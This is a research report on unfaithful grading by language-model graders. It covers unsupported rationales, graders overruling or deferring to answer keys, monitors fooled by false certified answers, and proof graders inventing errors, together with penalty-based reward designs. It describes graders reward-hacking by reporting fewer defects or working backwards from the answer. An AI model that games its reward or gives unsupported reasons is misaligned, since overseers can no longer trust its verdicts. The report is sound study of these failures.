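# Penalising unfaithful grading: making automated graders score what is in front of them

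## What unfaithful grading is and why accuracy does not reveal it

Developers use language models to grade pupils' exam answers, mathematical proofs and other models' replies. Papers call such a model a judge, a verifier or an autorater, and this report uses "grader" for all of them. Graders also score benchmarks and provide the signal from which other models learn. Grading is unfaithful when the material the grader had to judge from does not support its score or the reasons it gives for the score, even if the score is correct. There is no standard method or single research field called "unfaithful grading". Papers use the terms faithfulness, grounding, rationale consistency and meta-verification, which overlap in meaning but are not identical.

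### How a model grades, and how training shapes it

A grader has only the material in its prompt to work from. A short prompt in *TruthRL* (2025) contains a question, a model's answer and the correct answer, and the grader must return a brief explanation and a score of 0 or 1. A longer prompt for grading proofs, reproduced in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), contains the problem, a reference solution, a seven-point marking scheme and the proof. In this report, the visible evidence is the material in the prompt, the rubric is the marking scheme, the rationale is the grader's stated reasons, and the verdict is its score or decision. Some graders compare two answers and name the better one, and their verdict is called a preference.

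Many developers then train the grader by reinforcement learning. The model writes several gradings of the same piece of work, a rule gives each grading a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model so that gradings with higher rewards become more likely. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, distinguish rewards by where they fall. An outcome reward arrives only at the end of the response, and everything before the end earns zero. For a grader this usually means

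R = 1 if the verdict matches the correct label, and 0 otherwise.

*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes this as the dominant way to train judges, and points out that every word of the judge's response receives the same credit. When the verdict is correct, a sentence of padding is therefore rewarded as much as the sentence that picks the decisive criterion.

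Graders matter most where no mechanical check exists. A program can compare final answers in mathematics or run tests on code, but *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes that proofs, partial credit and open-ended answers have no such checker, so practitioners rely on learned rewards, which are easier to fool.

### A right answer through a wrong step

Suppose a pupil simplifies 16/64 by striking out the 6 on top and the 6 below, leaving 1/4. The answer is right by coincidence, because striking out shared digits is not a valid operation. The same method turns 36/64 into 3/4, when the true value is 9/16.

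Ordinary rubrics mark this severely. *Pass or Fail?* (2026), a study of Greek examinations, includes a rubric for a 12-year-old's mathematics paper that gives full marks only for a correct method with a matching result, and a quarter of the marks for a wrong method with some correct first step. A university calculus rubric in *Interpretability Framework for LLMs in Undergraduate Calculus* (2025) assigns 10% of the marks to the final answer and caps an incorrect method with relevant steps at 25–30%. Under either rubric, the pupil should get about a quarter of the marks at most.

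The grader first solves the problem itself, dividing 16 and 64 by 16 to get 1/4. It then finds 1/4 at the bottom of the pupil's page and gives full marks. Its rationale says that "the student divides numerator and denominator by their common factor and reaches the correct result," but no such division appears on the page. The grader did the division in its own reasoning and credited the pupil with it.

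On this script the verdict is wrong as well as unfaithful, so a teacher's label would expose it. But such scripts are rare. Suppose a class hands in 100 scripts, and a script passes only if its working is valid. In 70 the working and the answer are both right, in 25 both are wrong, and in 5 a right answer follows from faulty working. A grader that solves the problem and compares answers, without reading the working, agrees with the teacher on 95 scripts. If the labels were based only on the final answer, it would agree on all 100.

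The table sorts gradings by whether the verdict is right and whether the page supports the rationale, with the outcome reward for each.

| | Rationale supported | Rationale not supported |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict right** | The pupil divides by 16. The grader gives full marks and cites the division. **Reward 1** | The pupil divides by 16. The grader gives full marks for halving both numbers four times, which the page does not show. **Reward 1** |
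| **Verdict wrong** | The pupil divides by 16 in an untidy layout. The grader notes the untidiness, accurately, and fails the work for it. **Reward 0** | The pupil strikes out the sixes. The grader gives full marks for a division. **Reward 0** |

The two cells in the top row earn the same reward because the formula does not include the rationale. Training on this reward moves a grader from the bottom row to the top but does not favour either cell there. If comparing answers takes less effort than reading the working, the reward does nothing to keep the grader reading.

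More elaborate rewards can leave the same gap. *AdaGuard* (2026), a method for training judges of safety and policy compliance, has a correctness term worth +1 for a right verdict, −0.5 for a wrong verdict without reasoning and −1 for a wrong verdict after reasoning. The extra penalty applies only to reasoning that leads to a wrong verdict, so a right verdict earns the same +1 even if the reasoning behind it is unfaithful.

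Measurements show that graders with similar accuracy can differ in the quality of their rationales. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested two models on HelpSteer3, a set of answer pairs with human preferences. The models picked the preferred answer almost equally often, Qwen3-14B 74.1% of the time and RRM-32B 74.7%. A stronger model then compared each rationale with a reference rationale. Among the right verdicts, 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's rationales failed the comparison, as did 59.0% of RRM-32B's. Per hundred gradings, about 30 of Qwen3-14B's and 44 of RRM-32B's therefore had a right verdict but a rationale that failed.

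These figures measure departure from a reference, which is a looser criterion than lack of support. In the paper's example, a grader prefers a comforting reply because it uses a bulleted list. The reply does contain the list, but the list isn't what makes it better. The figures therefore show that graders can be equally accurate for very different reasons, but not that half the reasons were made up. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) divides the top row differently, applying a yes-or-no test only to rationales behind correct verdicts. A rationale passes if it names a specific, substantive difference between the answers, so "Answer A is more complete" fails.

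The counterargument in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), that rewarding correct answers also encourages correct reasoning, applies only weakly to graders. It concerns models that solve problems, where bad reasoning seldom produces the correct number. A pass-or-fail verdict has only two possible values, so even a coin toss matches the label half the time.

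### Where the unsupported material comes from

In the fraction example, the grader draws on its own solution. Graders may also fill in steps missing from the work they are grading. In a formal logic case from *LogicGraph* (2026), a derivation concluded that a system was "controlled" from the facts that it was operational and had dispensers, but left out the rule linking those facts to the conclusion. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the language-model graders passed it, apparently because they supplied the missing rule themselves. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports similar leniency. Its researchers inspected 17 solutions on which their completeness checker disagreed with GPT-5.4. The checker was wrong on 13, and in 10 of those it had accepted a solution that omitted an important step. Most of the 10 used a technique that could plausibly have led to a proof, which presumably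 made the gap easy to fill. The grading instructions in *RefGrader* (2025) forbid points for steps a student "might have known" but did not write down.

Another source of unfaithful grading is parametric knowledge, the facts a model remembers from training. A grader without an answer key has little else to judge a factual answer by, and its mistakes can spread to models trained on its verdicts. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or abstain, with another model as judge. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. The model trained on its verdicts then abstained on 98% of new questions about such capitals, but neither its overall accuracy nor its abstention rate revealed the loss.

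A grader can also rely on a hint, either a remark in the prompt that gives away the expected verdict or a label that has no bearing on quality. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached labels to answers and swapped them while leaving the answers unchanged. Graders favoured answers dated 2025 over answers dated 1950, and answers marked as written by a human over answers marked as written by a model. None of their rationales mentioned the label. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that graders rarely acknowledged such cues, though some open-weight models occasionally did.

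The remaining kind of unfaithful grading is invention, such as a quotation that the work does not contain or an error that nobody made. One remedy is a meta-verifier, a second model that checks whether the problems a grader reports are in the work. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites its use in DeepSeekMath-V2 to penalise imagined defects in mathematical reasoning.

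### Two meanings of "faithful"

A rationale is faithful, in one sense, when the visible evidence supports it. Anyone with the pupil's page can check whether it shows a division by 16, and a second model often can too, because the check compares one text with another.

Research on explaining models uses the word "faithful" differently. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model", and distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a warning from the researcher Camburu that an explanation can give a correct argument for the task without being faithful, since the model may have reached the same conclusion in another way.

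A grader can easily be unfaithful in one of the two senses but not the other. Suppose it compares final answers, decides on full marks, and only then adds an accurate description of a division the pupil did carry out. The page supports every word of the description, but the description played no part in the verdict. Comparing the texts will not reveal this. As Pan and colleagues put it, a reward model has access only to the generated text, so it cannot tell genuine reasoning from a justification composed afterwards.

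*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that existing indirect tests of faithfulness measure only whether a model's outputs agree with each other. One such test checks whether a model mentions a planted hint, but *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may repeat a hint while reasoning independently of it, or restate it in order to reject it. The label-swapping experiments provide stronger evidence because only the labels changed, so the labels must have caused the shift in verdicts, but they provide little evidence about any single verdict.

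Human graders have the same problem. Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026), in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, examined 400 gradings of 100 school essays by ten tutors and reconstructed each score from the rubric marks and the passages the tutor cited. The reconstructed scores changed a great deal when rubric entries were removed, but hardly at all when cited passages were removed. The researchers suggest that tutors may pick passages after deciding on the mark. However, part of this difference seems to come from their formula, which gives every passage under a criterion the same value and takes the average, so the result cannot change until all the passages are removed. The study gives some reason for caution about treating a teacher's stated reasons as a record of how the teacher decided, but it doesn't show much more than that.

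A faithfulness penalty computed from text can therefore enforce only that the evidence supports what the grader writes. It may or may not also change how the grader reaches its verdict.

### What a penalty should target

Penalising the grader for solving the problem would be a mistake, because it has to do some calculation of its own to know that 36/64 isn't 3/4. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that a grader judges partial progress less well when it has difficulty solving the problem and has no reference solution. Written reasoning generally helps as well, though not always. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) has its verifiers reason in writing before they judge, following earlier work that found this more stable than a multiple-choice format. In the HelpSteer3 results of Lai and colleagues, the share of right verdicts with a failed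 rationale fell from 20.5% for the chat version of GPT-5 to 11.7% for the version that reasons first, but rose from 24.9% to 29.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

The penalty should apply to conclusions about the student's work that the page doesn't support. A grader may freely use the fact that 16/64 equals 1/4 because both numbers divide by 16. But if it claims that the student divided both by 16, it should be able to point to the line where the student did so.

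The two simplest penalties act on such statements. Let V be the outcome reward, 1 or 0. A subtractive penalty takes away a fixed amount p when a check finds the grading unsupported:

R = V − p × U, where U is 1 for an unsupported grading and 0 otherwise.

With p at 0.5, the top row of the table becomes 1 and 0.5, and the bottom row 0 and −0.5. A multiplicative penalty uses a support score S between 0 and 1:

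R = V × S.

With multiplication, the top row becomes 1 and something lower, down to zero for a rationale with no support, while the bottom row stays at zero. The multiplicative form therefore treats an honest mistake and an invented one alike, whereas the subtractive form still separates them. Wang and colleagues multiply by a score for how well the grader's reasons agree with human reasons. Subtraction is familiar from rewards that discourage long answers, and Pan and colleagues list several of these.

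Either form of the penalty can separate gradings that the outcome reward scores equally. A common training algorithm, GRPO, scores each grading against the average of a group written for the same input. If all the verdicts in a group are right, the outcome rewards are identical and the group provides no training signal. With a penalty, the supported gradings score above the average and the unsupported ones below it. The size of the penalty p still needs justifying, and a grader may learn to satisfy the check by committing to very little. That would be reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

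Two baselines help to judge whether a grader used the evidence at all. An oracle baseline is the result obtained with trusted information, such as a teacher's transcription of the pupil's working with the faulty step marked. A blind baseline is the grader's result without the evidence, here with the working covered and only the question and final answer showing. In the invented class of 100, the grader that compares answers would still agree with the teacher on 95.

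## Judges and the answer key: overruling it and leaning on it

Researchers have found two opposite failures in how automated graders use answer keys. Some graders overrule the key when it contradicts what they learned in training, even though the key is part of the visible evidence and they only need to compare a short factual answer with it. Others rely on the key so heavily that they stop checking the argument leading to the answer. Measuring accuracy with correct keys hides both failures, because the key, the right answer and what the grader learned in training then all agree.

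### Swapping the key

To test whether a grader follows the key or its own memory, researchers have to make the two disagree. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct keys with false ones. They drew 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and SciQ (science), and 452 from FreshQA, which labels each question by how quickly its answer goes out of date.

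The researchers made most of their false keys in one of two ways. A random swap replaces the correct answer with another of the same type from the same set, for example changing the number of University of California campuses from 10 to 126. A plausible swap uses a wrong answer that GPT-5 wrote to resemble a human mistake, such as saying that Iceland consists of glaciers instead of volcanoes. They kept a plausible swap only if none of their thirteen graders accepted it as true.

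GPT-4o then wrote two answers to each question in full sentences, one matching the original key and one matching the false key. Each grader saw both answers under both keys, which makes four gradings per question. Whichever key it has, a grader that follows the key passes the answer that matches and fails the other. Lee and colleagues compute accuracy separately for each key and subtract:

gap = accuracy with the original key − accuracy with the swapped key

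A gap near zero means the grader follows a false key just as well as a true one. A grader that knew every answer and ignored the key would score 100% with original keys and 0% with swapped ones, a gap of 100 points. A grader that failed every answer would score 50% under either key, a gap of zero.

### Which graders overruled it

GPT-4o lost 37.3 points under random swaps on NQ-Open, 48.7 on SciQ, 27.1 on PopQA and 32.8 on FreshQA. It lost less under plausible swaps, between 8.4 and 22.0 points. For the Llama and Qwen models, the plausible-swap gap was below six points on every dataset except SciQ. Larger models did no better than smaller ones from the same family, and sometimes did worse.

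GPT-5, the newest model Lee and colleagues tested, never lost more than 2.8 points in any of the eight combinations of question set and swap, even though they write that all the graders suffered substantial drops. Reasoning before the verdict may partly explain GPT-5's small losses. Qwen-3-30B lost 28.9 points on NQ-Open under random swaps, while the version of it that reasons first lost 7.2. Reasoning helped the smaller Qwen-3-4B much less on SciQ, where its gap only fell from 44.3 to 40.0.

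The table shows random swaps on SciQ, the hardest set. Its last two columns separate the gradings made with a false key. A grader that followed the key would have 100 in both.

| Grader | Accuracy, original key | Accuracy, swapped key | True answers failed, as the false key requires | Key-matching answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 85.5% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 42.1% | 30.3% |
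| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 24.0% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 91.8% | 98.8% |

GPT-4o marked nearly every answer wrong, as though an answer had to agree with both the key and its memory. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-4B passed most answers that matched the false key and about three quarters of the true answers that contradicted it, as though agreement with either were enough. Lee and colleagues stress the rejection of answers that match the key. GPT-4o did this, but the reasoning models in the study mostly made the opposite mistake of passing answers that contradict the key.

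### Whether the grader is wrong to object

One of the random swaps produces a key that names Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. A human marker would probably report this as a misprint, so it seems a little unfair to penalise a grader for rejecting it. Lee and colleagues reply that the grader's job is to apply the key it receives, even when the key contradicts what the model has learned. Their case is strongest for facts that change, because a grader relying on outdated knowledge would mark a current answer wrong even though it matched the key.

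The standard prompt, a template that OpenAI published with its SimpleQA test, has no instruction for cases where the key looks false. Adding an instruction to use only the key, even where it differs from the grader's own knowledge, reduced GPT-4o's random-swap gap from 37.3 to 22.5 points on NQ-Open and from 48.7 to 34.1 on SciQ. Some of the failure therefore probably came from uncertainty about the task, but well over half of the gap remained on both datasets.

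The other remedies tried on GPT-4o had mixed results. Providing worked examples of grading with a swapped key had little effect under random swaps and made results slightly worse under plausible ones. Asking for written reasoning narrowed the plausible-swap gap on all four datasets (from 8.4 points to 2.1 on FreshQA) but widened the random-swap gap on SciQ to 66.2 points. A majority vote over several gradings with written reasoning gave similar results. An older grading template did even worse, with a gap of 74.3 points on SciQ.

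The researchers read 50 gradings in which written reasoning had turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one. In all 50, the grader cited its own knowledge to contradict the key. For the Mowgli question, it noted that the reference was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan. The researchers selected only gradings that had gone wrong, so these cases show how reasoning can lead a grader to overrule the key but not how often it does.

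### Is memory the cause?

As a control, Lee and colleagues had the grader answer each question without a key, kept the questions where its answer differed from the original key, and made that answer the new key. The gap nearly vanished on NQ-Open. They conclude that the graders can follow a replaced key and fail only when it conflicts with what they learned in training.

This control is weaker evidence than it looks. On these questions it is the *original* key that contradicts the grader, so a grader that always relied on its memory should have done worse with that key, giving a negative gap. A gap near zero suggests that the graders also accepted keys that corrected them. The new keys were also answers that a model had found credible, so plausible swaps are the fairer comparison. On NQ-Open, the plausible-swap gap was 13.0 points for GPT-4o but only 3.5 for Llama-3.3-70B, so the control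 removed a substantial gap only for GPT-4o.

Memory may matter only when the model has firmly memorised the fact. Two further results from the same study fit this. False keys naming famous people produced larger gaps than those naming obscure people, which Lee and colleagues attribute to models' stronger associations with famous names. On FreshQA, the graders followed false keys more readily for questions about fast-changing facts than for questions about permanent ones.

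*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) reports a much smaller grading experiment, in which GPT-4o and two human annotators marked the same 50 free-text answers against a key. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.90 between the two humans and averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and each human. The researchers had tried several grading prompts and kept the one that produced the best agreement with the humans, so 0.79 is more likely to overstate GPT-4o's agreement than to understate it.

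In Sun and colleagues' example of a disagreement, the question is whether a person can treat a toothache at home without a dentist. The graded answer agreed with the key, which was "Yes", but repeated a doctored passage that recommended sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o acknowledged the agreement but failed the answer for its dangerous advice. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the model's own knowledge. It could equally be a habit of penalising unsafe advice, and 50 answers marked by one grader are too few to tell how often either occurs.

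They also warn that stronger models may make the problem worse, naming GPT-5.2, but they never tested it as a grader. They rely on a question-answering task in which the model had to ignore a passage and answer from memory. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory and 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it. The model was following the passage over its memory, which is the reverse of overruling a key. Their more relevant result comes from a task in which the model had to answer *only* from the passage. It scored about 31 points lower with implausible contradictory passages than with agreeing ones, the widest such gap among their six models. But this task also tested answering rather than grading, and GPT-5's small losses in Lee and colleagues' grading test are evidence against the warning.

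### Evidence that disbelief does little

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, expected a strong conflict between memory and input but found a weak one. They mainly studied models that turn structured data into sentences, but they needed graders to score the results and checked those graders carefully. Each grader received a set of facts and a sentence another model had written from them, and rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully the sentence conveyed the facts. The facts served as the answer key. Some were true, some were fictional, and some were false because the researchers had swapped names or dates, so that the Battle of White Mountain (1620) was dated to 2013.

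The researchers also asked each grader, separately, whether each sentence was true, fictional or false, then compared its scores with their own on a sample of 540 sentences. Kimi K3, their main grader, gave the sentences it labelled false a mean score of 4.05, while the researchers gave them 3.77. For the sentences it labelled true, the means were 4.38 and 4.33, so the researchers' scores differed more between the two groups than Kimi's did. DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview scored about 0.20 lower than the researchers on sentences it labelled true and 0.25 lower on those it labelled false. Relative to the researchers, neither grader was much stricter on sentences it labelled false than on those it labelled true.

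When Kochelka and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the facts were true, they found a slight preference for true inputs. Kimi scored more leniently than humans on both kinds of input, by 0.35 on true ones and 0.16 on false ones.

These results are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues because the facts were deliberately obscure, drawn from questions about Czech and Slovak local knowledge. Kimi judged 44.4% of the true sentences to be false, and DeepSeek judged 44.7% of the false ones to be true. A grader that hasn't reliably learned a fact has little basis for overruling the input. The study therefore shows that a false input alone doesn't necessarily disrupt grading, but it doesn't test the famous facts on which overruling was worst.

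It also shows how a grader's bias can be mistaken for a fault in the work. False inputs lowered the writing models' faithfulness scores by 0.177 points when DeepSeek was the grader and by 0.049 when it was Kimi, which agreed better with the humans. A developer who trained writing models on DeepSeek's scores would be penalising them partly for the grader's reaction to the subject matter.

### When the grader checks only the answer

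An answer key covers all of a short factual answer but only the last line of a physics derivation. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked whether giving a grader the correct final answer helps it check the reasoning or only tells it which conclusions are wrong. They call their graders monitors because they are interested in having one model oversee another's reasoning.

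Three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each solved 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, in numbered steps. This gave 237 solutions with whatever mistakes the models happened to make. Physicists annotated 174 of them, and two language models annotated all of them through debate. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. In the end, 130 solutions were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite a false step, like the pupil who strikes out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

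Eight graders had to say whether each solution contained an error and, if so, name the first false step. The researchers varied what the graders knew about the correct answer. They report how often a grader named the right step in a faulty solution, and they report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty solutions the grader flags and the share of sound ones it passes. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

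| What the grader knew about the answer | Balanced accuracy | First false step named exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.637 | 0.261 |
| The correct answer, described as unverified | 0.712 | 0.291 |
| The correct answer, certified as known to be correct | 0.796 | 0.379 |
| Nothing at first, then the certified answer and a chance to revise | 0.783 | 0.418 |

The rise in balanced accuracy need not mean better checking, because a rule that only compares final answers with the key, and flags any that differ, scores 0.888, higher than every average in the table. The rule catches the 83 wrong answers but misses the 24 concealed errors, so it flags 83/107, or 0.776, of the faulty solutions. It passes all 130 sound ones.

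Among the faulty solutions, the improvement came from those with wrong answers, where the certified answer raised the graders' flag rate by 0.299. On the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, the flag rate changed by −0.083 (95% interval −0.196 to +0.030), which shows no improvement and no firm evidence of decline, even though the prompt warned the graders that a correct answer can follow from a false step. The certified answer also made weak graders look strong. Qwen3-32B was close to guessing without it, with a balanced accuracy of 0.528 compared with 0.844 for Anthropic's Fable 5, but with it the two models caught 96.2% and 98.8% of the solutions with wrong answers, respectively.

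The graders got better at finding the false step, so the certified answer helped somewhat with checking the working. But the share of faulty solutions they flagged at a step after the first error also rose, from 0.209 to 0.347. Yeadon and colleagues think the graders may be working backwards from the conclusion, though their design can't establish this.

The 24 concealed errors are weak evidence for any claim about reading, because the argument for the answer failed in only two of them. The rest were slips that the solver repaired, errors in side remarks, or calculation errors that left the result unchanged. A grader that passed such a solution might have judged the error harmless, although it had instructions to report any false step.

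### Changing only the certified answer

The stronger evidence comes from a paired test of seven of the eight graders. Yeadon and colleagues kept each solution the same and changed only the answer given as correct in the prompt.

They first took 82 solutions with wrong answers and certified each solution's own wrong answer as correct. Compared with a truthful certificate, the false one cut the flagging rate by 65.9 percentage points. It also left the rate 38.9 points below what the same graders reached when given no answer. Even models that were good at finding errors unaided were misled. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84.1% of these solutions when given no answer and 26.8% under the false certificate, and Fable 5 went from 83.3% to 19.2%.

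The false certificate also made graders pass solutions whose errors they had already found. In 177 cases, a grader working without the answer had identified the exact false step. The grader then passed 2 of these solutions when given a truthful certificate and 98 when given the false one, even though the step and the reasons for thinking it false were still on the page.

The reverse test used 50 sound solutions. The researchers certified as correct a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question, and flagging rose by 0.580. Of the 199 new flags, 165 were for a step in the middle of the working rather than the conclusion, although the reference labels list no error there. Graders of proofs also invent errors without a false key, as the next section describes.

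Deferring to a certificate can be rational, because a grader that knows the right answer can infer that a solution reaching a different one went wrong somewhere. The form the grader had to fill in had no way to report that the conclusion must be wrong but that it couldn't find the cause. Yeadon and colleagues accept that a reliable certificate is legitimate evidence, but they object that a score obtained this way mixes two abilities, reading an argument and comparing answers. The inference also doesn't justify the 165 invented diagnoses, since knowing that a solution contains an error doesn't reveal which step contains it.

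False certificates also occur outside experiments. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 benchmark questions and judged that 16 had an incorrect or physically defective key. Like the 82 solutions above, a solution that reproduces such a key would reach the grader with a faulty answer and a matching certificate.

Three conditions may explain why these graders deferred to a false key when those of Lee and colleagues overruled one. The physics questions were hard enough that the graders probably had no remembered answer to compare with the certificate. The false answers were mistakes that capable models had really made, so they were closer to plausible swaps than to random ones. The prompt also described them as known to be correct. No experiment has varied these conditions together, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, newer models may overrule keys less often and rely on them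 more.

### Consequences for a penalty

For short factual answers, the key is the standard, so a verdict that contradicts it is unfaithful even if the grader is factually right. An outcome reward based on ordinary keys would rarely penalise such verdicts. On SciQ, GPT-4o would earn the reward on 98.5% of gradings with the original keys, and its reward would drop only when the keys were changed. Training would therefore have to include false keys. If half the keys were false, the average reward for a grader that knew every answer and ignored the key would fall from 1 to 0.5. Lee and colleagues suggest fine-tuning graders on such conflicts, but they haven't tried it.

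The same training could do harm where the work is an argument, because it rewards the grader for matching the key, which it can do without reading the work. The rule that only compares answers gives the right verdict on 213 of the 237 physics solutions, so its average outcome reward would be 0.90. If the reward also required the grader to name the first false step, the rule would receive nothing on the 83 wrong answers. Its average would drop to 130/237, or 0.55, the same as for a grader that passes everything.

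Rewarding graders for finding the right location also has a drawback, because people disagree about which location is right. When the physicists and the debating models both named a false step in a solution, they named the same one only 51.4% of the time. A penalty for missing the labelled step would often punish a grader for choosing a nearby step that was also defensible.

The certificate swap could serve as a check during training. The developer would have the grader mark the same working twice, with a different certified answer each time, and deduct reward if its claims about particular steps changed. For this to be fair, the grader would have to be allowed to report that the conclusion contradicts the key without naming a cause. It would also need a reward for finding real errors, because a grader can be consistent without distinguishing sound work from flawed work. In Yeadon and colleagues'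 paired test, the false certificate moved DeepSeek V4 Flash least of the seven graders, lowering its flag rate by only 0.195, but that model had flagged 94.5% of solutions before it saw any answer, including nearly all the sound ones.

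## Proof graders that invent errors or repairs

Suppose a student wants to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even. She writes both numbers as 2k + 1, adds them to get 4k + 2, and notes that this is even. Because she used the same k for both, her argument covers only the case where the two numbers are equal. A grader that fails the proof for dividing by zero has invented an error, because the proof contains no division. If the grader passes it because she "clearly meant two different letters", it has invented a repair that she didn't write.

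Two research teams have trained graders with a penalty for invented errors. In both cases, a meta-verifier checks the errors the grader reports, and the grader loses reward if they aren't real. This check mostly misses invented repairs. To address those, researchers have changed how the grader arrives at a grade without changing its training.

### Full reward for the wrong reason

For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) needed a grader whose scores could serve as the reward for a model learning to write proofs. They collected 17,503 problems, favouring olympiads and team selection tests, and had a DeepSeek model write proofs and refine them over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a random sample of the proofs. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to one with a fatal error or critical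 gap.

The grader received the problem, the proof and these criteria, but no reference solution. It had to summarise the issues it found and then give its own score. Its first reward was

R = R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |grader's score − expert's score|.

R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise. A grader that misses the expert's score by half a point loses half the reward.

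If the expert gave the odd-number proof 0, a grader that also gave 0 would earn the full reward of 1, whether it pointed to the repeated k or to an imaginary division by zero. This loophole exists only for flawed proofs, because a grader that invents an error in a sound proof will normally also lower the proof's score and lose reward.

### Checking the reported errors

To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues asked mathematicians to read the grader's analyses and score the quality of each as 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained a meta-verifier to predict these scores, using the same format and score rewards as before. The meta-verifier reads the problem, the proof and the grader's analysis. Its main job is to check whether each reported defect exists and whether the grader has analysed it accurately. Under its instructions, it need not solve the problem or decide whether the proof is correct.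 Shao and colleagues argue that checking reported defects is easier than finding defects from scratch.

The meta-verifier gives 0 if all the reported defects are unreasonable and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them are reasonable, or the grader reported none, it looks for inaccurate wording and for a score that doesn't fit the listed defects. Either fault reduces the rating to 0.5, and otherwise the rating is 1. The grader's new reward multiplies this rating, R_meta, by the earlier terms:

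R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

The table applies the formula to the odd-number proof. It includes an expert score of 0.5 as well as 0, because a lenient expert might treat the repeated letter as a minor slip. It assumes the right format and a meta-verifier that follows its instructions without error.

| Grader's analysis | Reward if the expert gave 0 | Reward if the expert gave 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
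| Reports the repeated k, gives the expert's score | 1 | 1 |
| Reports the repeated k and a division by zero, gives the expert's score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reports only a division by zero, gives the expert's score | 0 | 0 |
| Reports nothing, gives the expert's score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reports nothing, gives a score of 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Under the original reward, every row except the last would have earned 1. The new term distinguishes the honest analysis from the invented one, as Shao and colleagues intended. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies a similar reward to graders of images, and other researchers reward the reasons behind preferences. Later sections cover both.

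### Whether the reward favours short lists

The meta-verifier checks only the defects that the grader reports. Under its instructions, an analysis that reports no defects counts as reasonable even if the proof has obvious errors. A grader could therefore protect its rating by reporting fewer defects, and only the score term discourages this.

How well the score term does this depends on how serious the error is. Suppose a grader has spotted a possible error, believes with probability q that it is real, and thinks the proof is otherwise sound. If the error would be fatal, reporting it and scoring the proof 0 earns q on average, while staying silent and scoring it 1 earns 1 − q. Reporting therefore earns more on average once q exceeds one half, as it did under the original reward.

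If a suspected error is minor, reporting it and giving 0.5 earns q on average, where q is the probability that the error is real, because an invented error earns nothing. Staying silent and giving 1 earns 0.5 if the error is real and 1 if it isn't, or 1 − q/2 on average. Reporting is therefore better only when q exceeds two thirds. Under the original reward, reporting would have earned 1/2 + q/2 on average, and the threshold would have been one half. The penalty therefore shifts the better choice from reporting to silence only when q is between one half and two thirds.

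A grader that has found one fatal error has a stronger reason to stop. It already scores the proof 0, so reporting a second real error adds nothing to its reward, while reporting an invented one cuts the reward from 1 to 0.5. The grader therefore does best by reporting the error that justifies the score and leaving out anything doubtful. This is harmless if only the score matters, but a student or model trying to fix the proof would lose useful warnings.

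In the fourth row of the table, a grader that gives the right low score but lists no defects earns only 0.5, because its score doesn't fit its empty list. It would earn nothing if it guessed a defect and got it wrong. This is arguably a sensible incentive. Unlike the physics graders of the previous section, a grader that recognises a bad proof but can't locate the flaw can leave the list empty and keep half the reward.

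### What changed after training

On held-out proofs, the average quality of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Shao and colleagues report that its scores were as accurate as before, but give no figure. If the grader had simply stopped reporting errors, its scores would probably have become less accurate, because it would have scored flawed proofs too highly.

But the meta-verifier itself measured the rise. Training had rewarded the grader for high scores from this model, so some increase was likely even if the grader had only learned what the model scores highly. Listing fewer errors would also have raised the figure, and Shao and colleagues don't report how many errors the grader listed before and after. New expert ratings would have been better evidence.

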